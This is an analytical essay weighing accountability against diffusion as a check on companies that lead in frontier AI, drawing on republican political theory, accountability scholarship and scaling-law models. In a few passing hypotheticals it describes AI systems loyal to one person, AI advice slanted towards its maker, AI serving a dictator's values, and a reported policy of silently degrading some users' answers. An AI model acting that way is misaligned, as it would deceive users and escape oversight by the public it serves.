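# Should concentrated AI power be checked by accountability or left to diffuse?

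## The two positions and what they disagree about

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Other developers usually release comparable models within months, often with open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Some people who build or study AI think this spread of capabilities, called diffusion, keeps the leaders in check well enough. Others think whoever leads must answer to somebody before it can use its lead against others or make it permanent.

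Suppose a company has a model that nobody else can match for about six months. It could sell the model to everyone, sell it only to customers it chooses, or keep it in-house and use it to design the next one. The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration* that companies already use some models without releasing them. What, if anything, should constrain the company during those six months, and what should constrain it afterwards, when rivals have the same model and the company may have a better one?

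### What a few companies can hold

People who argue about "concentrated" AI often have different things in mind. The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates the development of models from the provision of AI services and from control over what the systems do. Development is concentrated if few organisations produce the leading models, which can be measured by their share of computing power, revenue or research advances. Provision is concentrated if few companies run the models and sell access to them. As for control, a single president could in principle command every important system, or billions of users could each give their own instructions. Each of the three can vary without the others. For example, a company with a six-month lead would be the only developer at its level, but it could license its model to a dozen cloud providers and let their customers choose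 the tasks.

One reader objected that these form a chain. Whoever holds the models and the hardware can cut everyone else off, so users have control only as long as the owners permit it. The essay's author answered with the example of Amazon, which has the final say over the servers it rents out but lets customers run what they like because it depends on the rent. Contracts and law could protect users further, much as they protect a depositor's claim on a bank. This answer fits ordinary times but is weaker here, because for six months the customers have no equivalent model to switch to, and a company that gains more from using its model than from renting it out can do without them. The author conceded that control might turn out to be more concentrated than it looked, and that a government could always nationalise all of it.

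Even a monopoly on AI capability does not automatically confer power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect capabilities to keep rising without limit, and focus on the next step, where a capable system acquires enough power to do catastrophic damage. Before a new model can change the world, people have to build products, get permissions and rearrange organisations, a process that took decades with electricity. 80,000 Hours, which worries far more about concentration, agrees that having very good AI does not by itself put anyone in charge of key institutions. It describes how AI might lead to such control: a company could grow so rich that governments depend on it for revenue, AI systems in the army could turn out to be loyal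 to one person, or the advice citizens get from their AI tools could favour the firm that made them.

It is unclear how slow that conversion would be. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves grant, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. A developer that uses its own model internally also avoids much of that wait. The holder of the power may not be a company either. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus attributes most of the risk that a tiny group takes control of the future to routes involving a head of government.

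### What it takes to be accountable

In everyday use, "accountable" is a compliment that roughly means "well-behaved". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given body was accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition also applies to AI.

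Scholars disagreed about the last element, and some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only handing over information. The sanction can be a fine, but a minister may also have to resign, a forum with a veto may block a decision, and sometimes the ordeal of explaining oneself on television is enough. The forum can also leave the consequence to someone else, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves it to parliament to press the minister.

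Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied the same account to AI and took Magna Carta as the model case. In 1215 the barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number as a forum. Any four of them could bring a grievance to the king or his chief justice and demand redress, backed by the barons' military force. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, and that neither market pressure nor the law is now strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. An actor with enough power can refuse to answer. The forum also depends on the actor for most of its information, which seems an especially awkward problem when nobody outside the company has used the model.

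Transparency falls short of this standard. If the leading company publishes a long safety report, it gives a forum useful information but does not submit to a forum's judgement. Consultation also falls short, because the public gives its views beforehand but does not judge what the company then does.

Good intentions differ from accountability. In a later paper Bovens distinguished accountability as a quality of someone's behaviour from accountability as an institutional arrangement. Only the arrangement still works when the people at the top change or change their minds. An episode from mid-2026 shows the difference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a policy that could silently degrade some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers protested and the company reversed course. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power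 in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), thought the reversal beside the point, because the company had assumed the decision was its to make. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he wrote. Under Bovens's definition one could say that the researchers acted as an informal forum and that bad publicity was the sanction. But nobody could compel the company to explain itself, and the researchers could protest only because the policy had come to light.

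Accountability in this sense mostly judges conduct after the fact, but Bovens argues that it also restrains actors beforehand, because they foresee the judgement and adjust. A company with a six-month lead will be more careful in month two if it expects a hard hearing in month seven. This works only if the forum will still be able to impose consequences in month seven. Lock-in, in which a temporary lead turns into power that others can no longer remove, matters so much to the dispute because it would remove both the later judgement and the reason for earlier restraint.

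### The two arguments

Few people hold either position in a pure form. Set out with its premises showing, the argument for relying on diffusion runs like this:

1. A lead in capability lasts only months before rivals or open-weight models match it.
2. In those months the leader cannot do anything both very harmful and irreversible.
3. Once others have the same capability, competitors and well-equipped defenders limit what any one holder can do with it.
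4. So the power checks itself, and a special apparatus for checking it is unnecessary, or at least not worth its costs and dangers.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, came close to this in an August 2025 post, reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He wrote that five large American companies were competing hard at the frontier and that no single entity held all the power. In the fuller text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he repeated the investor Balaji Srinivasan's remark that many models had converged on similar capabilities, so one should expect a balance of power. Sacks cautioned that the race was dynamic, "so this could change".

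Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg goes further in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), calling balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejecting the idea that extreme concentration could be the safe path. He wants companies to put superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in everyone's hands, because he thinks competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026), a column whose author discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, replies that spreading a system around does nothing to make it controllable. That is true, but it concerns unsafe machines and mostly doesn't answer Zuckerberg's point about powerful owners.

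The argument for accountability has more steps:

1. Even a short lead can do serious harm while it lasts.
2. The leader can also spend the lead on things that outlast it, such as money, government contracts, or a research programme that now runs faster than anyone else's.
3. Followers who match the old model do not thereby take those things back.
4. Bodies able to question and sanction a company take longer to build than the lead takes to run out.
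5. So they have to exist before the lead does.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra makes much of the case for the second step in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She accepts that the top companies are within a few months of each other, but she worries about what will happen once AI does most of the work of improving AI. If progress speeds up enormously, a gap of a few months will mean a far larger gap in capability, and the leader's systems might then outclass every other defence. She writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." She says this depends on how fast the acceleration is.

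80,000 Hours gives reasons why the result could be hard to undo. Strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do the work and the fighting, and AI systems could go on serving a dictator's values after the dictator dies. The same article also gives opposing arguments. The feedback from AI research may be weak, ordinary regulation may cope, and people who distrust their own AI systems may hesitate to use them in a coup. It adds that stronger government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power, which is probably the best reason for supporters of diffusion to be wary of the fifth step.

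Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, focuses more on who makes decisions about AI today than on coups. Austin argues that a few executives and officials make the major choices without political accountability, though 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation, and that there is limited time to build something more democratic.

So both sides can agree that followers catch up within months and still disagree about everything else. The first premise of the diffusion argument is also ambiguous. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly, while the cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising. Followers therefore catch up with what the leader had earlier. After six months, others can match the company's old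 model, but the company may well have a new one that nobody can match for another six, so it could stay ahead even as each capability spreads.

### Diffusion as something to build

Konwinski belongs to neither camp, because he agrees that power over AI should be spread widely but denies that this will happen by itself. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, he notes, and the universities that produced much of the underlying research can barely get access to the systems built on it. He compares AI to the internet, which telecom and computing incumbents had strong incentives to keep closed. Its openness "was not inevitable" but resulted from decisions by particular people, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, to keep the basic infrastructure free for anyone to build on.

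He therefore proposes a research commons, an institution shared by universities, industry and the public sector and funded with public and philanthropic money. It would give independent scientists frontier-scale computing and access to the best models, so they could do relevant work without joining a private lab. He says he is not asking for openness at all costs.

Sacks described a market that he thought had already produced competition, and someone who relies on that description has no particular reason to fund anything. Konwinski claims that the description will stop being accurate without the funding. He admits that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest labs, and he hopes that scarcity will push it towards research they overlook. The commons would therefore probably not close a six-month gap. It would also create another competitor rather than a forum, so the company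 in the example would still owe nobody an explanation.

Some leading developers also promise wide availability. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that the first step is to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably on what people really want over the long term. Superintelligence should then become "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", with users free to act within broad bounds that society decides. Altman does not say who would judge that the first step was complete, and until someone does, the developers keep the power they have. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he was still worried about too few people controlling AI, and that he warned against people who would trade away a lot of liberty for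 safety. OpenAI's strongest models were still closed at the time, and although Altman's stated aim may be sincere, nobody can hold the company to it.

Critics of restriction do not all favour concentration. Toner opposes indefinite efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because the policing would grow ever more invasive and still fail. She favours short delays that give society time to prepare, and says explicitly that her argument does not cover the frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents are a smaller problem than a deployer so large that its failure could bring down civilisation, so they recommend decentralisation and resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2026 essay, they note that people on both sides of the wider argument about AI risk support transparency requirements and auditing. They object to emergency restrictions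 partly because governments impose them by decree, outside the procedures that keep governments democratically accountable.

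## Moral arguments for waiting and for building checks early

Suppose the company with the six-month lead behaves well until its rivals catch up. It charges a fair price, tells governments what its model can do and doesn't break into anyone's computers. If only harm counts, nobody has a complaint, and any checks on the company were a waste of money. But one old tradition in political philosophy holds that people can have a complaint even if nobody was harmed.

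### Power that goes unused

The tradition is republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. Roman law contrasted the free person with the slave, who lived under a master's will, and a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds a theory of freedom on that contrast. In this theory, someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if they never use that power. Interference covers removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving you about it, or credibly threatening any of these. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. The employees are still dominated, because they need the employer's permission to speak freely.

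He gave a historical example in conversation with Persuasion, an online magazine. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonists, but passed another act declaring that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists were free of the tax but still subject to Parliament's will. Konwinski has a similar complaint about Anthropic, which withdrew its policy of degrading answers but kept the power to adopt another. He thinks the incentives of a few organisations are moving AI towards this kind of concentrated power without anyone planning it.

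Pettit holds that domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. So a company does not dominate anyone merely by having the best chatbot on the market, but it might well do so if its unreleased model could get into most people's bank accounts and private messages.

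On Pettit's account, people can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who discovers afterwards that they were at another's mercy "in a certain period" learns that they were less than fully free during that period. But whoever holds the power must know they have it. This has an odd result for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. A company would begin to dominate people on the day its own safety team reported a dangerous capability.

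Pettit also distinguishes two kinds of possibility that arguments about AI often confuse. It may be possible *for* a company to break into your accounts, because it has the model and only has to decide to do so. Or it may be possible *that* the company will one day gain control nobody can remove. In the first case the company already has power over you, so you have a complaint however unlikely it is to act. In the second you only risk being dominated, which should worry you in proportion to its probability. A lock-in that has not happened is therefore not yet a wrong, and anyone who wants checks because of it needs to estimate how likely it is.

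### Whether six months counts

Pettit's definition has no minimum period, so both short and long leads are objectionable under it. A defender of temporary power has several replies.

One argument comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose book *The Pecking Order* (2023) Pettit criticizes. Kolodny thinks our real objection is to being set beneath another person, and that an inequality of power is bad, or seriously bad, only if nothing tempers it. It is tempered if it is episodic, if it reaches into few areas of life, or if people can easily escape it. A six-month lead in a product that customers can refuse does well by that test. It does less well if banks, hospitals and ministries already use the product, since Kolodny considers the state's power untempered partly because it reaches widely and is hard to avoid.

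Pettit replies that Kolodny makes the problem too easy to solve. If the problem is inferiority, the stronger party can end it by refusing to use or endorse its power. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. On Kolodny's view, it would be enough for Torvald to be thoroughly well-meaning and perhaps to regret the law. It would also be enough for a company's chief executive to sincerely dislike having so much power, even though the next chief executive might not dislike it.

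*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) offers the defender a better reply. Suppose a man with a gun stops you in a park. You are at his mercy, and Pettit has said that he dominates you. Dorothea Gädeke objects that if having the gun is enough, he dominates everyone in the park he could shoot, including the sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing it at, domination is just another word for interference. She concludes that domination needs a social structure behind it, so an ordinary mugger is dangerous but does not dominate. His power disappears when a policeman comes round the corner, whereas a slaveholder's power is robust because courts and neighbours uphold it whatever he is like.

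A temporary lead resembles both the mugger's gun and the slaveholder's title. Like the mugger's power, it will disappear when circumstances change. But property law, trade secrecy and investors keep the company in possession of its model, and no passer-by can stop it. Gädeke also allows that a mere absence of institutions can be a structure, since it systematically favours whoever is strongest. The reply is weaker still because she treats domination as a position somebody occupies. A company that keeps renewing its lead never gives that position up, and the position would also stay occupied if three companies took turns to lead. I think her argument excuses, at most, a company that gets ahead once and whose rivals then catch up.

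The defender can also draw on Pettit, who says the law need not guard every liberty. In his view, social norms, the wish for esteem and the fear of ostracism are sometimes "manifestly enough" to keep the powerful from using their power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that theorists variously describe dominating power as arbitrary, discretionary or heedless of the interests of those under it, though many agree that it lacks some control or limit. A company's fear for its reputation, with rivals half a year behind, might be enough control for a model on public sale. But when only the company's staff have seen a model, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether that fear restrains the company.

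The expectation that a lead will end does matter morally, though. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's test to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate. Pettit requires that the governed be able to contest what a power does to them, which they can do only if they can tell when its interference is arbitrary. Rost finds that a permanent and radical gap in ability makes this impossible, and that better institutional design would not fix it. While a lead is short and the gap modest, outsiders can still follow what the company is doing and object, so both sides have a good reason to want leads to stay short.

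### Leaving and complaining

People under another's power can leave or object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, some of its customers or members leave, and managers learn from the lost revenue that something is wrong. Others stay and protest, organise or vote. Diffusion relies on exit, since it gives people another supplier to switch to. Accountability gives people a voice without their having to leave, backed by a forum in Bovens's sense.

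Republicans have mostly trusted voice, and Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, argues that they have neglected exit. His subjects are marriages, jobs and local government, but his book gives diffusion a more serious moral basis than the claim that competition is brisk. He draws on Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a thousand customers is obliged to all of them a little but, unlike a feudal dependant, depends absolutely on none. If people have many providers to choose from and can easily leave any of them, each provider has to serve their interests or lose them. People don't have to complain, and often they don't even have to leave, because a husband who knows that his wife could afford a divorce is more likely to listen to her. Similarly, an AI supplier will listen more to a bank that could move to an open-weight model next week, so exit and voice can support each other.

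Exit and voice can also work against each other, which is the better-known half of Hirschman's book. The customers who care most about quality tend to leave first. When a public school declines, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it pay for a private one, and the remaining families lose their best advocates. With AI, large firms with the engineers to run an open-weight model themselves would presumably leave first, and small firms and individuals would be left with a supplier that has less reason to listen. Taylor's remedy is to make leaving even easier. He thinks the security of the most vulnerable falls at first as leaving gets easier, because only the advantaged go, and then rises once the vulnerable can go too. Konwinski's research commons would make leaving easier for scientists.

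Exit restrains power only if the law permits people to leave, they can afford to, and their leaving hurts the abuser. During the six months of a lead, they have no equivalent alternative. Even afterwards, business users of large models complain of high switching costs, according to the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. Having alternatives is also not always enough. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* argues that workers with reasonable options can still be structurally dominated, since they may depend on an arrangement that no single employer controls. Someone free to choose among five AI companies might likewise depend on terms that all five impose.

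Exit also fails for people who were never customers. A patient may have an operation cancelled because criminals used a model to shut down the hospital's computers. A job applicant may be rejected by software the employer chose, and a protester may face police with better surveillance than they had last year. None of them has a subscription to cancel, and the developer loses no revenue when they object. Diffusion can make their position worse, because once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot cut the criminals off. People in these positions need voice, through a court, a regulator or a legislature.

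Exit is the weakest protection against governments. Taylor concedes that leaving an abusive national government is very hard for everyone except big corporations and a global elite. If nonplus is right that most of the danger of extreme concentration involves heads of government, a competitive market for AI models will not give a way out to the people who most need one.

Taylor nevertheless distrusts attempts to strengthen voice directly. Officials would have to decide whose complaints deserve help, and they may use that discretion to take bribes, favor their own class or promote an ideology. Giving the state more power to command also gives interest groups more reason to try to control it. He prefers breaking up monopolies and paying for people's exit, though he admits that antitrust officials need discretion too. He concludes that republicans should weigh private domination against public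 domination case by case, and he expects them to disagree.

### Rivals as a check

Supporters of dispersal often make a stronger claim than Taylor's. They argue that several strong companies restrain one another even if nobody switches between them. The classic text is *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), in which James Madison defended the separation of powers in the new American constitution: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Zuckerberg borrows vocabulary from that constitution when he describes interests that check and balance one another.

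Madison's branches of government, however, each had legal means to obstruct the others. A president can veto a bill, the Senate can refuse an appointment, and Congress can remove a judge. Madison wanted officials to have both the motive and the constitutional means to resist encroachment, and he called this an auxiliary precaution, in addition to the government's dependence on the people. AI companies have strong motives to resist one another but very few such means. A developer cannot veto a rival's training run or inspect the rival's unreleased model. It can build a better product, which limits the rival's profits but may not help the hospital patient.

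John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952) comes closer to the situation of a few large firms. Galbraith thought that competition among sellers had faded in much of American industry, and that strong sellers were now held back mainly by the customers and suppliers they bargained with, which he called countervailing power. A retail chain could force down the price of tyres when a single motorist could not, and a union could push up wages in a similar way. Countervailing power did not always arise on its own, so he wanted the government to help weaker groups organise. He also saw that it stopped working when demand was very strong, because a company could then grant the union its raise and pass the cost on to customers. The maker of the only AI model of its kind faces demand that strong. A ministry buying for a whole country would bargain hard in an ordinary year, but it might take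 whatever terms it could get while the maker held its lead.

The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* applies this idea to AI. It proposes that existing bodies should each govern AI in their own field. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a procurement officer could decline to buy the tools. None of this needs a new law, and a company that might have captured a single regulator would have to satisfy many bodies. The essay argues that freedom has depended on power "being answerable to more than one authority at a time". This proposal disperses oversight rather than the companies, which is much nearer to what Madison had in mind. The essay concedes that no number of these bodies can cure the concentration of frontier development itself. One reader added that taxi drivers, if consulted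 as the relevant experts, would have an incentive to declare self-driving cars unsafe.

An old objection to dispersing power only among the companies is that each may still answer to nobody. Magna Carta let twenty-five barons hold the king to its terms, but an unfree peasant had no such body to protect him from his own lord. Similarly, five AI companies could balance one another while each treated the people under its power as it liked. They could also depend on the same suppliers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds that the market for applications looks lively while other layers of the industry are concentrated, so companies that compete in applications may all rely on the same few suppliers.

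Kolodny would go further and ask whether rivals that *could* combine already dominate everyone. Pettit says no, because a group that has not formed is not an agent. But he accepts that people form such a group without a formal agreement if each knows the others would back them. Five companies that knew they would support one another against a regulator might be such a group.

Rivals are still useful, because they hire away staff who know what goes on inside a company, and their engineers can judge its claims better than most officials can. A forum that can question a company will do better if someone outside the company understands the technology. Rost makes a related point about the imagined superintelligent authority, under which normally independent checks begin to fail together because they all rely on the same capacity for oversight. If courts, insurers and journalists all had to rely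 on the leading company's own account of what its model does, they would in effect be a single check run by that company.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The timing of any check raises a problem named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so entangled with the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. The usual example is the motor car. A major concern of an early British inquiry into cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. Half a century later, cars had remade cities. Ivan Illich, an Austrian priest and critic cited by the Cosmos Institute, called this kind of dominance a radical monopoly, because the law can break up a car company but cannot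 easily make an unwalkable city walkable again.

Advocates of waiting tend to quote the first half of the dilemma. They argue that regulators writing rules today would be guessing, and might produce the equivalent of a dust ordinance. The Cosmos Institute argues that a central regulator cannot have the relevant knowledge about AI in cancer medicine, because oncologists produce that knowledge by using the tools. Advocates of early checks quote the second half. Austin warns that AI governance is being decided now, and Konwinski recounts the history of the early internet. Both assume that choices made in the first years will be hard to reopen.

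The arguments for early checks and for waiting can each be turned against their supporters. Rules can become as entrenched as the technology they govern, and an agency that starts with a mistaken idea of the danger may keep it for decades, along with the staff and lobbyists who have adapted to it. But waiting is sometimes irreversible too. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so letting capabilities spread while we learn about them may make the choice permanent before we have learned anything.

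Collingridge still thought control was possible. He recommended flexible technologies and decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours early checks such as a power to demand documents and question executives. Such a power requires little foresight, and a legislature could let it lapse after five years. It would also supply the missing knowledge that is the first half of the problem. A detailed licensing code based on today's models would require much more foresight and would probably be wrong. Accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a sanction, however, and officials can misuse even a modest one.

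### A sum with invented numbers

A small calculation shows where the two sides part company. Let *h* be the harm a lead does each month, *T* its length in months, *p* the chance that it turns into lock-in and *L* the loss if it does. Checks prevent a share *r* of that harm and cost *c* to build and run. There is a chance *q* that the company or some official captures them and turns them to private ends, with a further loss *K*. Building early is then worthwhile if

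*r*(*hT* + *pL*) > *c* + *qK*.

The following numbers are invented. The unit is one month of ordinary harm, so *h* = 1, and *T* = 6. Lock-in is as bad as a thousand such months, so *L* = 1,000. Checks prevent half the harm (*r* = 0.5) but impose a burden of 2, and the expected loss from capture, *qK*, is 3, so the right-hand side is 5. If lock-in is impossible, the left-hand side is only 3 and waiting is better. For the left-hand side to reach 5, the bracket must equal 10, which requires *pL* = 4 and therefore *p* = 0.004, so checks are worth building if the chance of lock-in is above 0.4%.

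People who disagree about the policy can dispute almost any of these quantities, and the answer moves a good deal when they do.

| Change to the invented numbers | Who might argue for it | Build early if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.4% |
| The lead does no harm short of lock-in (*h* = 0) | Someone who expects rivals and defenders to cope | 1% |
| Checks prevent only a tenth of the harm (*r* = 0.1) | Someone who thinks regulators know too little | 4.4% |
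| Captured checks cause a lock-in of their own (*K* = 1,000), with *q* = 1% | Someone who fears governments as much as companies | 1.8% |
| The same, with *q* = 10% | Someone who expects capture to be common | 19.8% |
| Each lead runs into the next (*T* = 12) | Someone who thinks the leader will stay ahead | Any value, even zero |
| Lock-in is ten times worse (*L* = 10,000) | Someone who counts many future generations | 0.04% |

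Supporters of diffusion typically want a low *p* and a short *T*, while supporters of accountability want a high *L*. An enormous *L* would shrink the threshold towards zero, but *K* could be enormous too, because a captured regulator with power over every AI company might cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. If lock-in and capture are equally bad and checks prevent half of the lock-in risk, building checks early makes sense only if lock-in without them is at least about twice as likely as capture.

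So *q* matters more than its place at the end of the formula suggests. The R Street Institute, citing its own scholar Adam Thierer, says the leading AI companies often write the rules that bind them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that people who equate regulation with capture underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes", in a remark quoted in the Substack essay *taxi driver*. His view calls for caution because he runs one of these companies, though the processes he describes would bind his firm too.

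The formula also compares checks now with no checks at all, but waiting may instead mean building better checks next year, when officials know more, so that *r* is higher and *c* lower. Delay means accepting the risk of lock-in during that year. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it favours waiting only if officials learn faster than power becomes entrenched.

If domination is wrong in itself, the calculation omits a harm. One could try to include it by adding, for example, one unit of harm for every month in which people live under the company's unchecked power, and assuming that checks remove half of this harm too. The benefit of checks with no lock-in risk then doubles from 3 to 6, and checks are worth building at any value of *p*. Taylor, who wants to minimise the total of private and public domination, might accept this method but would insist on counting the regulator's own power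 against the checks.

Many republicans would say that being subject to unchecked power doesn't belong in a sum of expected costs and savings. A colonist who objected to Parliament's claim to tax at will would not have been satisfied to hear that the expected tax was low. A particular person has this complaint against a particular holder of power, and savings for other people don't answer it. The formula also counts having a say only as a cost. In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman observed that voice, usually a chore, can become something people want for its own sake.

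The quantity *r* fits Pettit's view worst, because it measures harm prevented. If a court could stop the company from using its model against the public, but the company never wanted to do so, the court would prevent no harm in those six months. Then *r* would be zero, and by that sum the court would be a waste. For Pettit, the court would still be crucial, because people's safety would no longer depend on the company choosing not to harm them.

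## Mathematical models of whether AI capabilities converge

How long a lead lasts, the *T* in that calculation, depends on two opposing trends. The richest developers spend more on training every year, while cheaper computation and better algorithms help everyone. Several researchers have worked out mathematically which trend has the larger effect, and the answer depends on how one measures the gap between a leader and a follower.

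### Cheaper computation helps followers and leaders

Training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to chips that perform more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. They distinguish an access effect, where any given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can reach it, from a performance effect, where any given budget buys a higher level, which helps the rich too. Tucker and colleagues had already described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

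Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As computation gets cheaper, the large company reaches X first and may have no competition for a while. The medium-sized firm reaches X next, and then the individual. By then the large company has moved on to things neither of the others can do, so it is still ahead even though all three have X.

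In practice, large budgets also grow. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think this growth widens the lead of developers with large budgets, at least for now.

The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best laboratory can hardly improve on a student's version. Even then, a leader might keep the customers it won earlier, because it has built its model into products that are inconvenient to leave. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only as illustrations and did not estimate the slopes, so they could not calculate how fast a lead would grow or shrink.

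### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calculates the capability gap between a leader whose spending rises every year and a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. In its model, the gap grows, peaks and then closes, even though the difference in spending keeps growing.

They start from a regularity called a scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. If a developer uses *C* operations well, the loss is about

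*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵.

No amount of computation can lower the loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. More computation shrinks only the second term, the excess loss, and halving that term takes roughly 90 times as much computation.

At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ operations. Both developers start there, with an excess loss of 1070 × (10²⁰)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ = 0.85.

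After that, their computation grows at different rates. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective computation therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The leader gets the same improvements and also raises its spending 3.57-fold, so its effective computation grows 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14-fold.

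Raising these factors to the power −0.155 gives the yearly change in excess loss. The follower keeps 0.809 of its excess loss each year and the leader keeps 0.664. After *t* years the gap between them is therefore

0.85 × (0.809ᵗ − 0.664ᵗ).

At first the gap widens, because the leader's loss falls faster. But the leader's loss soon gets close to the floor, while the follower's is still falling. The gap is widest when both losses are falling at the same speed, which happens after 3.3 years. The size of the starting budget doesn't affect this result. For a developer with a fixed $1 million, the gap would also peak 3.3 years after the year when $1 million was enough to train the best model. For $1,000, that year was 2017.

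| Years | Follower's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap | Follower's excess loss divided by leader's | Years the follower is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3.3 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 | 9.6 |

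By year ten the leader uses about 336,000 times as much computation as the follower, but its advantage is only 0.09. By year twenty the advantage has shrunk to about 0.01, and this narrowing is the convergence in the paper's title.

The last two columns come from the same curves but show the follower falling further behind in time. In year ten it reaches the loss that the leader had after about five years, so it is nearly five years behind, and in year twenty it is nearly ten years behind. In this model the lag keeps growing while the gap in loss disappears, whereas supporters of diffusion usually base their argument on a short lag.

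Real followers also raise their spending. The leader's effective computation grows 14-fold a year, or about 3.7-fold every six months, so a rival that always has a little over a quarter as much would stay six months behind. Its excess loss would always be about 23% higher than the leader's, but the absolute difference would shrink as both excess losses fall.

The later rows of the table should not be taken literally. To follow the formula for twenty years, the leader would have to spend about $113 trillion on a single model, roughly the world's annual output. Gundlach and colleagues tried stopping the growth in spending after five years and found that this changed the gap little, because extra spending added so little by then. The exponent matters more. With the value of 0.057 from an earlier scaling law, the peak comes after nine or ten years instead of three.

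People who only want to use a model catch up much sooner. The authors estimate that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year. Under the scaling law, a well-trained model that is ten times larger has used about a hundred times as much computation in training, so users gain quickly on the leader until they can afford to run the best model. They also need access to that model, which a leader can refuse by keeping it in-house.

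### How well the assumptions hold

Gundlach and colleagues checked their predictions against MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models at any price, as the calculation for users suggested. The data gave less support to the training calculation. Because developers rarely disclose their training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough substitute, which is public only for open models. They call these data inconclusive, but if anything, the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or growing.

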